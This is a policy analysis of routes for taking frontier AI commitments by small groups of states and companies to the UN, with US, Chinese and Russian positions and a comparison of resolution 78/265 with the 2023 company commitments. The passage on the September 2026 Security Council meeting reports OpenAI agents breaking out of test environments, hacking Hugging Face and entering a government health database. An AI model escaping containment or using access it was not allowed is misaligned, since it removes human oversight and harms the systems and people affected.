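# Taking Frontier AI Commitments Made by Small Groups of States and Companies to the United Nations

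## How a text agreed by a few states becomes a rule for all

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models. Training one takes vast numbers of specialised chips, the electricity to run them, a great deal of money and a research staff that few employers can assemble. Very few places have all of these. Most governments therefore have no frontier developer under their jurisdiction, although people in every country use the models and would share in the harm if one went badly wrong.

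Since 2023 governments and companies have made a series of commitments about the risks of these models, and small groups wrote nearly all of them, partly because small groups can work quickly. A handful of states that host the developers, or are close to those that do, can settle a text in months, with the companies that will have to carry it out in the room. A law-journal note, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), lists four new international texts from the last three months of 2023. They came from the G7, China, the AI Safety Summit in Britain and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of states that promotes joint work on the technology. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles, with only a few states continuously active in the most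 significant ones. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states had no representation in seven major AI governance initiatives, as Mills (2026) reports in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*.

The term "club text" covers any instrument that a limited group wrote and that others may join but did not draft. Five club texts, or families of them, are candidates for the United Nations:

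- The Hiroshima Code, the G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, is a list of 11 voluntary actions.
- The Seoul commitments are promises that 16 companies first signed in May 2024, chiefly to publish a safety framework: a policy on which model capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards, and when the company would stop.
- The Bletchley Declaration is a statement on AI risk that 28 states and the European Union endorsed in November 2023, and later summits added declarations of their own.
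- The International Network, a group of government bodies that test advanced models (safety institutes), has run joint tests since 2024 and is developing common practices.
- Export controls on AI chips are rules by which the United States and some of its partners decide who may buy the hardware.

The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments set out what companies should do, while the rest mainly concern the conduct of governments. The difference matters at the UN because its members are states. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the AI recommendations of UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, are addressed to governments and leave companies to be reached through them. A UN version of a company code would work the same way, so someone would have to change "developers should" to "states should see to it that developers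 do".

### Three routes with different legal force

Universalizing a text agreed by a few states means giving it standing for all 193 UN members. The three legal routes are a General Assembly resolution, a treaty and a binding Security Council decision. Members can endorse the text as it is or negotiate their own version, or the Council can impose it on them.

The General Assembly is the easiest of the three. Under Article 10 of the UN Charter, it may discuss almost anything and make recommendations to states. It can bind them only on the UN's own business, such as the budget, elections to UN bodies and the admission or expulsion of members (*General Assembly*, The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law). Every member has one vote, and none has a veto (Better World Campaign, *UN System, Explained*, 2025).

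Most questions in the General Assembly need a simple majority of the members present and voting, but recommendations on international peace and security need two thirds. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, as EconoTimes reported in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). That was a simple majority of the 136 votes cast, but two thirds would have required 91. EconoTimes reports 47 abstentions and the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), reports 42, but the difference doesn't affect the result because abstentions do not count towards the majority. The draft leaves out military uses of AI, which makes it easier to treat as an ordinary question when the full Assembly takes it up in December. A text about catastrophic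 risk or weapons could need two thirds.

*How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide, defines consensus as adoption without a vote, which any member can prevent by requesting one. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, because states may let a text pass and then explain what they dislike about it. The guide says that roughly 80% of resolutions are adopted this way, but it is undated and the practice has weakened. At one meeting in 2023, the Second Committee approved 14 of 16 texts by consensus, according to the United Nations press release *Second Committee Approves 16 Resolutions, including on Achieving Gender Equality*. At the meeting that approved the Russian draft, 12 of 13 texts went to a recorded vote. Two meetings are too few to establish a trend, but other evidence is consistent with one. In a United Nations press release from December 2025, Denmark, speaking for the EU,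 regretted that members had called votes on almost all the previously consensual texts of the Third Committee, which deals with human rights. In March 2026, a text on International Coffee Day went to a vote and passed 150 to 1 with one abstention, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's list of votes, *UN General Assembly, 80th session* (EDA, 2026). A vote on an AI text is therefore no longer remarkable in itself, and an observer can learn more from the margin and from which states were on the losing side.

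Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can order all UN members to act against threats to the peace. Chapter VII of the Charter gives it this power, and under Article 25 members agree to carry out its decisions. The Council must first determine, under Article 39, that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It can then require measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations. Nine of its fifteen members must vote in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto the decision. The Article 39 step is awkward for most club texts, because the Council would have to find that frontier AI, or some particular misuse of it, threatens international peace. That finding would more naturally support a requirement to keep weapons-related capabilities away from terrorists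 than a requirement to publish transparency reports.

A treaty is also binding, but only on the states that join it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024 and invited states from outside Europe to sign too. Golpayegani and colleagues count 18 countries and the EU as signatories, and report that none had ratified it as of March 2026. Ratification is the step after signing by which a state accepts a treaty as binding. Eighteen months without a ratification is not unusual for a treaty, but AI can change a lot in that time.

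### The steps of recognition

The verb in a resolution determines how much standing an outside text receives. The weakest option is "takes note of". The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”*, adopted as decision 55/488 on 7 September 2001, restates that these are "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval", though diplomats outside the UN sometimes present "takes note of" as mild approval. A resolution that took note of the Hiroshima Code would only record that the code exists.

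"Welcomes" is warmer and expresses approval that somebody produced the text, without committing members to everything in it. "Endorses" approves the text itself, though in an Assembly resolution it still imposes no duty. In September 2025, for example, the Assembly endorsed the New York Declaration on a two-state solution for Israel and Palestine, which a conference co-chaired by France and Saudi Arabia had produced in July. The vote was 142 to 10, with 12 abstentions, and the United States voted against, according to a United Nations (2025) press release. So the Assembly can endorse a text from a separate conference even when a permanent member of the Security Council objects.

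After that vote, Latvia and the Marshall Islands, which had both voted in favour, said that their votes did not amount to recognising a Palestinian state. Bulgaria said that parts of the declaration needed further clarification. Governments can qualify their endorsement of a text in this way. A government could likewise vote to endorse the Seoul commitments and add that it saw no need for new domestic law.

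A resolution can also annex the outside text, which means printing it as part of the UN document. This protects the wording from loose paraphrase, but if the G7 revised its code the following year, the UN document would still contain the old version. Another step is to ask states to report at intervals on what they have done about the text. The last is to oblige states to apply it, which requires a Security Council resolution with language such as "decides that all States shall". The usual model is Resolution 1540 of 2004, which required every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors.

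These steps need not happen in order, and one resolution can take several at once. In *Resolution 2803 (2025)*, the UN Security Council welcomed an American plan for Gaza, endorsed it, annexed it and requested a written progress report every six months from the Board of Peace, the body that was to oversee the plan. But when the Council addressed carrying out the plan, it used "calls on", which diplomats ordinarily read as weaker than "decides". For a voluntary AI code, the request for reports may well be worth more than the endorsement, because without reports outsiders do not learn whether the participants kept their promises.

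### What it means to block a text

A permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution only by voting against it, not by abstaining. Resolution 2803, for example, passed by 13 votes to none with China and Russia abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)*, 2025). A permanent member that dislikes an AI text but does not want to be blamed for blocking it can therefore abstain and let it pass.

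A state that votes "no" in the General Assembly can break consensus, but it cannot block a text unless enough others join it. In February 2026, the United States objected to the appointment of members to the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed all 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations press release *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. A state can object more quietly by disassociating itself from part of a text. According to a United Nations transcript, Argentina's delegate in the Second Committee disassociated the country from every paragraph that was inconsistent with its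 foreign policy.

The third way a state can block a text is to host the companies concerned and decline to take part, which requires no vote. Whether or not it votes for a resolution, a state can choose not to apply it to the developers on its territory. It can also decline to join a treaty, which leaves those developers uncovered. On many subjects one absent state makes little difference, but frontier AI is unusual because a single state could host a large share of the world's developers. Its non-participation is therefore a more serious obstacle than a lost vote at the UN.

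Other governments can partly address this by controlling access to their markets. The EU's AI Act binds private companies directly, and it applies to providers outside the EU when their systems' output has effects inside it, as Golpayegani and colleagues explain. A state with a large market can impose a standard on a foreign developer even if the developer's own government ignores that standard. A small state acting alone probably cannot, because the developer can afford to leave its market.

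### What endorsement can add and what it can cost

The most obvious gain from taking these texts to the United Nations is legitimacy, since most countries had no part in writing them. At the February meeting, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, and repeated the bloc's call for frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. Another gain is wider coverage. The next capable developer may appear in a country outside the small groups, and if a text already applied there, that country would not have to be persuaded to join.

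A UN text also gives people a standard to cite. Legislators can copy it, buyers can write it into contracts, and other organisations can build on it. This has happened with softer AI principles, when the G20 based its own on the OECD's 2019 recommendation. Regular reporting, if requested in a resolution, would let outsiders compare what governments promised with what they did.

It is harder to say how large these gains are. The UN guidance on decision-making says that states are less likely to carry out a resolution they did not vote for, and that consensus has helped ensure the widest possible implementation. Both claims are plausible, but the guidance was written to teach students how to run a mock UN and gives no measurements. The case for legitimacy rests more on reasoning than on evidence that Assembly approval has changed how AI developers behave.

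Consensus weakens the wording first, because if one delegation can end it, the easy way to keep it is to remove whatever that delegation cannot accept. The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, 78/265 of March 2024, had more than 120 co-sponsors and passed without a vote. According to the law-journal note on its adoption, it set out goals and principles but created no rules and began no process for drafting a binding instrument. The note also describes how closely the resolution ties AI to sustainable development, with calls for funding, technology transfer and digital infrastructure in poorer countries. Those aims are why many member states negotiate at all, since they have no frontier laboratory to regulate and a serious shortage of computing power, though someone concerned mainly with catastrophic risk may see them as displacing safety. The resolution gives an idea of what 193 states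 could agree on in favorable conditions, but it cannot prove that a precise safety code would come out equally vague, because it did not try to universalize one.

Updates would probably be slower too. The OECD, with 38 members and eight other adherents, revised its 2019 recommendation in 2023 and 2024 to keep up with the technology. Revising a text among 193 states means reopening it to every state that disliked it the first time. A resolution can also help governments deflect criticism for doing nothing, because those that voted for a safety text can point to their vote when critics ask about their laws, even though an Assembly recommendation doesn't oblige them to have any.

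Much depends on who writes the text. If the Assembly endorses a small group's text unchanged, the precise wording survives, but states that had no part in writing it are asked to approve other people's work. If those states reopen the text, they become its authors, but every exact threshold and deadline can be renegotiated. One compromise is to annex a short technical text to a broader resolution, provided the excluded states get something they want in the resolution.

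### Five questions for each text

Whether a particular club text could make the journey, and whether it should, depends on the answers to five questions:

1. What does the text require, and of whom?
2. How well do its addressees keep it now?
3. By which route could it go up: an Assembly resolution, a Chapter VII decision or a treaty?
4. Who would block it, and would they do so by veto, by breaking consensus or by staying away?
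5. What would endorsement add to the text, and what would it remove?

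## What the United States, China and Russia accept and refuse

A government may oppose taking a text to the United Nations because of the forum, the content or the authorship. It may think that the UN, or one UN body, should not deal with the subject. It may dislike what the text asks for, such as a licence before a company can release a model. Or it might accept the wording but resent that other states settled it first.

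Drafters can address an objection to content by changing the words, and an objection to authorship by reopening the text to negotiation, though this may make it less precise. An objection to the forum is harder to address, since no wording will satisfy a government that does not want the UN to adopt anything. Governments often mix the three objections and tend to put forward the one that sounds most principled, so it helps to check what the same government has agreed to elsewhere. If it accepts a duty in a deal with one rival but refuses the same duty at the UN, it probably does not object to the content.

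Much of the recent evidence comes from a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In July, agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government health statistics database. Three heads of AI companies and a scientist also put ideas to the Council.

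### The United States

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI on behalf of the United States at three international meetings. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", as Klare reports in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025). At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI". He also complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all member states, kept up an atmosphere of fear, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September 2026 he warned the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

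That last version is slightly softer, because it allows talks that do not produce rules. American conduct also softened. The United States stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue in September 2025, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In July 2026 it sent a White House adviser to the first full session in Geneva, who spoke about adoption and economic growth, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The United States attended only at working level and made no commitments by doing so.

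The reasons for the refusal include all three kinds of objection. CSIS quotes the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which complained that many international efforts favour "burdensome regulations" (an objection to content) and cultural agendas at odds with American values. The plan also objected to growing Chinese Communist Party influence over these efforts, which is partly an objection to the forum and partly to the likely authors. Kratsios also argued in New Delhi that policy focused on safety and speculative risks entrenches the leading companies and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. This argument has some force against licensing schemes, whose costs burden small companies more than large ones, but much less against the Hiroshima Code or the Seoul commitments, which are aimed mainly at developers that are already large.

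The United States wants other countries to adopt American technology rather than agree on global rules. An executive order of July 2025 aimed to spread American technologies, standards and governance models abroad. Kratsios told the Council that September that he wanted American AI to be the global benchmark, with partners building "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American infrastructure. A country that adopted this technology would get many of its practical rules from the chip supplier's security conditions and the model developer's testing practices. No assembly votes on those conditions, and customers have little chance to change them. The approach still leaves room for joint texts. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative.

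American domestic policy is a fair guide to what content Washington could accept. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of 2 June 2026 that lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or clearance. A UN text that made such access compulsory would demand more of American companies than their own government does. If the text only encouraged access, it would go no further than the order, so any American objection would have to be to the forum or to whoever drafted the text.

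President Trump's remarks in November 2026 fit this pattern. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which reports the interview, adds that on the same day Trump opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology and promised not to allow it. The two statements are compatible if the guardrails are few and light, but they give a drafter almost nothing specific to put in a text.

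The American position has also changed before. The United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, during Trump's first term, and led the General Assembly's first AI resolution under President Biden, as CSIS recounts. The current administration objects to the UN as a forum, but a later one could quickly drop that objection.

### China

China wants the UN to be the main forum for AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, supports discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. It states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use the technology, and it opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others from doing so. Few G7 governments would object to its safety provisions, which call for human control of AI and for testing and assessment according to the level of risk.

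The following year China took part of this programme to the General Assembly. Resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, passed without a vote on 1 July 2024, with American support and more than 140 co-sponsors. Capacity-building means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, data, computing power and institutions they need to use AI. The resolution covers only non-military AI and encourages technology transfer on mutually agreed terms. It also calls for a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase China can quote against export controls. It places no safety duties on developers, which is one reason so many states could support it.

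China judged correctly that the governments voting at the UN wanted capacity-building. Tanner and colleagues report that more than 1,500 written submissions came in before the Global Dialogue's Geneva session, and that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building is therefore the obvious thing for the sponsor of a frontier safety text to offer governments, and China has already made that its subject.

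China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 again treated the UN as the main venue for AI governance and tied rule-making to closing the digital divide. Beijing published it three days after Washington published its own plan. At the Security Council that September, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls. In the same debate, China called for every nation to take part in AI governance so that it would not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". CSIS sees the programme as an attempt to weaken American leadership and win influence, because rules made by international consensus would dilute the influence of the leading technology power. That may well be right, but China could seek influence and still vote for the rules it proposes.

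China's ambassador, Fu Cong, repeated much of this on 23 September 2026. He warned against major powers using their dominance in AI to pursue "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China also asked for more open-source cooperation and for technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight. That last request is useful to anyone hoping to universalize a company code, because it puts China on record as supporting government supervision of developers. But China gives up little by making it, because it already regulates its own companies and the leading foreign ones are American.

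Experts close to the Chinese system also seem comfortable with safety content. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) argue for a UN-centred system and devote a chapter to AI's rapid transformation and major risks. They wrote it for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and several state institutions, though one of the two leads works at Cambridge. The report also criticises countries that seek strategic advantage through export controls and "technological blockades". China would have few obvious grounds for rejecting the content of a frontier safety text if it left out anything that could justify such controls.

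### China's objection and its own organisation

China has meanwhile been building a smaller group of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit later that year. In July 2026, 29 countries, or 15% of the UN's membership, signed the agreement to establish it. They included no Western countries and few African ones, although Africa has 54 of the UN's 193 members and many of the countries with the least computing power.

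The founding agreement looks very much like a club text, since any country that joins later will presumably have to accept terms it did not write. China can reply that its complaint was about rich countries shutting out poor ones, which an organisation meant to spread the technology does not do. That reply is fair on access to technology, but it does not reconcile the agreement with the broader principle that all states should help write the rules, because 164 of them have not signed it.

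China's other signatures suggest a narrower objection. China joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and signed the Paris summit declaration in 2025. Neither is a UN document, but China took part in both summits. Beijing thus appears to object mainly to groups that exclude China. If so, it is much more likely to object to the Hiroshima Code than to the Bletchley Declaration, because the G7 wrote the code without China.

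Few African states have signed, but the agreement is only a few months old, and governments can be slow to join an organisation that may ask them for money and staff. Still, the low number suggests that developing countries that vote with China on capacity-building will not automatically follow it into a new institution. If the organisation does grow, China may need the UN less. Tanner and colleagues already see an ambition to build an alternative institutional structure.

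### Russia

Russia's deputy permanent representative told the Council on 23 September 2026 that reducing the risks of AI means, first of all, ensuring human control over how it functions. The official said that states should decide on those controls at the national level, and that any international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, as Xinhua reports in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

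Each condition would limit a UN text. If states set the controls nationally, a resolution can call on them to have rules for frontier developers but can hardly specify a threshold or provide for inspectors. If the talks are intergovernmental, companies may give evidence but not negotiate. That would be a change for texts like the Seoul commitments, which exist because companies agreed to them. If everything requires consensus, Russia can block any wording without using its veto.

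Russia is not alone in the first of these. In the Council's 2025 debate, members disagreed about whether AI should be governed centrally or through national frameworks, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, a short summary from a civil-society project. The United States also wants decisions about its developers made in Washington. But Russia accepts the UN as a place for states to negotiate, while the United States resists rule-making there. A resolution that told every state to supervise its developers "in accordance with national law" would therefore largely meet the Russian objection but not the American one.

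Two months after the Council meeting, Russia's own draft on AI governance passed the Assembly's Second Committee with 57 states voting against it. Russia evidently does not apply its demand for consensus to its own texts. Its diplomats are likely to insist on consensus for texts that others draft, so a G7 government that brought one to New York should expect to face that demand repeatedly.

### France and Britain

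France wants the UN to make rules and sees a role for the Security Council. As Council president, it called the September 2026 meeting and argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the Council's remit. France's foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN framework and set up a global governance mechanism, Xinhua reports. Liberia agreed about the remit, calling any technology that affects war and sovereignty "squarely within the purview of the Council". France had also backed a statement on AI and international security by four Council members in December 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

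Britain chaired the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, at which China warned that the technology should not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. In 2025 Britain's deputy prime minister called for formal measures on military AI. In September 2026 the foreign secretary said governments must ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent. None of this suggests that Britain would veto a frontier safety text, and a British government might well propose one.

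### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have also resumed direct talks on AI. Their officials had last held formal AI talks in May 2024, as Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua University scholar, notes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a dialogue between their governments, and negotiators took up AI during trade consultations that September. After Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

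The two announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" and said "in November 2026". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference in names is a bigger problem for a warning system than for diplomacy, because the two sides need to agree on which systems the warnings cover.

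The United States and China had publicly settled little else by mid-November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public documents did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack, a mistake the channel is meant in large part to prevent.

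The Chinese side apparently wanted more detail. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, cites people involved in the negotiations and lists three subjects for November. Negotiators would first agree on how to grade risks and what counts as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents must be reported, how quickly, with what information, and what the consequences would be for failing to do so. The third subject was a wider setting for AI talks in which more countries could be heard. The American list only partly overlapped with this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report of a speech on 10 November.

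Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there is no public sign that their officials held the separate round of talks both sides had promised. By early December neither government appears to have announced one. On the day of Bessent's speech, Secretary of State Marco Rubio described technical-level conversations with nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Bessent had said beforehand that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. Five days after that meeting, a picture caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due in November. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet again.

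Shenzhen did produce one substantive agreement. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as AsiaOne reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is an American official's account of a conversation, and "major" can be interpreted broadly. But the agreement limits the use of AI, and the United States accepted it with its main rival despite saying that it totally rejects global governance.

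The simplest explanation is that Washington gains more from a bilateral deal and gives up less. About 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and about 15% is in China, according to figures from the UN's Scientific Panel on AI reported by Tanner and colleagues. A promise from Beijing therefore covers most of the foreign capacity that might worry an American president, and promises from the other 191 UN members would add comparatively little. A bilateral channel also has no secretariat that could extend its own mandate and no majority that could outvote the United States, and either government can let it lapse.

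This suggests that the United States objects partly to the forum rather than the content. Washington is willing to discuss incident warnings, testing before release and human control over military force, and all three appear in texts that someone might take to the UN. But the guardrails are undefined, nothing published binds either side, and Trump would still oppose strong regulation if the same subjects came up at the UN as obligations. Telling 192 governments that an American model has escaped control is also riskier than telling one rival in confidence, because some of those governments might exploit the weakness.

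China's behaviour is less consistent with its stated principles than America's. It argues that every country should take part in AI governance, yet it agreed to a channel that other countries cannot join and whose warnings they have no right to receive. Yuyuan Tantian's third subject is a hint that Beijing may want to widen the arrangement later. If China proposed at the UN a general duty to report serious AI incidents, the United States would have to explain why it would not promise other countries the warning it had promised Beijing.

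## Club texts already taken to the General Assembly

Governments have taken the work of small groups to the General Assembly twice. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 on civilian AI, which American officials traced to promises by AI companies. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI, which grew out of a series of summits and an American declaration. These two cases are the best evidence of what the Assembly does to a club text.

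### From company promises to resolution 78/265

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined them in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* describes the General Assembly resolution as based on these commitments. It also cites an administration official who said that the commitments had led to the G7's Hiroshima Code. If so, the Assembly has already passed a text that shares its origin with that code.

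The wording supports the official's claim, although the official had an interest in linking the resolution directly to the White House. The commitments appeared in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), repeats "safe, secure and trustworthy" throughout. The companies promised to report their models' "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and paragraph 6 of the resolution uses nearly the same phrase.

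Comparing the texts requires two terms. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out how it can fail. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| Subject | What the companies promised in 2023 | What the Assembly adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Red-teaming by insiders and outsiders, with attention to biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks and to models that copy themselves | Measures to test for, prevent and mitigate risks before deployment, with no outside testers and no list of dangers |
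| Security | Protection of unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff | More investment in safeguards, including physical and system security, with no mention of weights |
| Flaws and incidents | Bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who find weaknesses | Ways for users and third parties to report vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents |
| Sharing information | A forum for companies to share information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, working with governments | Sharing "on mutually agreed terms" among those involved in a system's life cycle |
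| Labelling AI output | Watermarks or records of origin for audio and visual content | Watermarks or labels for digital content generally, "where technically feasible and appropriate" |
| Public reporting | A report on each significant new model, with its safety evaluations | Public awareness of what AI can and cannot do, and disclosure of how risks are managed |

The labelling commitment carried over best. The Assembly widened it from audio and images to digital content in general, but it applies only where feasible, so anyone can avoid it by claiming that labelling isn't feasible. The Assembly also broadened incident reporting. The companies had offered rewards for finding weaknesses, and the Assembly added misuse and actual incidents to the things people should be able to report. Neither text names a body to receive the reports or sets a deadline, so the wider version is still far from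 a working alert system.

The Assembly's text weakened the security commitment most. The companies had promised to restrict access to model weights to staff who needed it and to set up a programme for detecting insider threats. A government could meet the Assembly's version by spending more on almost any kind of AI security. The Assembly's text kept testing before release but dropped the outside testers, who were the main check on companies that assess their own models.

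The resolution also leaves out the dangers that worry frontier AI researchers. Nothing in it corresponds to the companies' promises on biological weapons or self-replicating models, and the nearest phrase is a reference in the preamble to "compound threats from malicious actors". The change of scope partly explains this, because a list of weapons risks would look odd in a text that also has to cover uses such as crop forecasting. Where the companies' promises mentioned particular models, they covered only generative models more powerful than anything then on the market. The Assembly wrote about all non-military AI, from the stage before design to decommissioning, and mentioned "advanced" systems only once, in the clause on sharing information.

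The Assembly's text also differs from company commitments in who has to act. When a company promises to publish a report, it is clear whether it has done so. In paragraph 6, the Assembly "encourages" member states, "where appropriate" and in line with their own priorities, to promote safe AI by, among other things, "encouraging effective measures" for testing. On testing, then, governments are encouraged only to encourage others, and it is hard to see how a government could fail to comply. The Assembly addresses companies separately only in paragraph 9, where it encourages them to obey applicable law and follow the UN's principles on business and human rights. It does not ask governments to report on what they have done.

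The firmest language is in paragraph 5, where the Assembly called on all states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. The Assembly also added many subjects the companies had never discussed, including seven sub-paragraphs on help for developing countries and others on copyright, minority languages, women's access to technology and the effect of AI on jobs. The last of the companies' eight commitments, to use AI against society's greatest problems, had been the vaguest, but the Assembly organized the whole text around it, under the heading of sustainable development.

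The comparison doesn't show when each item dropped out, so it can't establish that the other 192 members were responsible for every omission. American diplomats may have left the weights and the weapons risks out of their first draft, either because they expected objections or because they wanted a general text. The White House reported nearly four months of negotiation and said that the result "squarely addresses the priorities of many developing countries". The development material therefore probably grew during the negotiations, but it remains unclear who removed the missing items.

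Resolution 78/265 does not mention any club text. Its preamble takes note of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the work of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, among other UN products. The White House commitments, the G7's code and the Bletchley Declaration received no formal recognition, not even the neutral "takes note of". Universalizing the club texts by rewriting them probably made the resolution easier to accept for states that had not taken part in any of those initiatives, but it also means that nobody can cite the resolution as UN approval of the G7's work.

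Roll Call reports that Russia and China, which typically oppose American initiatives at the UN, both backed the resolution. In 2024, states could therefore reach consensus on an AI safety text that imposed no duties.

### How military AI reached the Assembly

The Biden administration kept military uses out of resolution 78/265 and handled them separately, which removed the subject most likely to divide the great powers. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, nevertheless hoped the negotiations would be a model for talks on the responsible military use of AI, as Mishra reports in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

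Those talks had begun outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in The Hague in February 2023, and a second followed in Seoul in September 2024. At the Hague summit, the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration listed non-binding practices that other governments could endorse, such as testing systems rigorously and being able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

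In the autumn of 2024 the two summit hosts brought the subject to the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. The Assembly adopted their text as resolution 79/239 that December, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions. The United States voted in favour and Russia voted against.

This resolution started a follow-up process, for which 78/265 had made little provision. It led to the Secretary-General's first report on AI in the military domain, published in 2025, which Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin describe in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* as part of a wider growth in such discussions. Russia voted against the resolution but still made a substantial contribution to the report. A government that opposes a process may still want its views on the record once the process exists.

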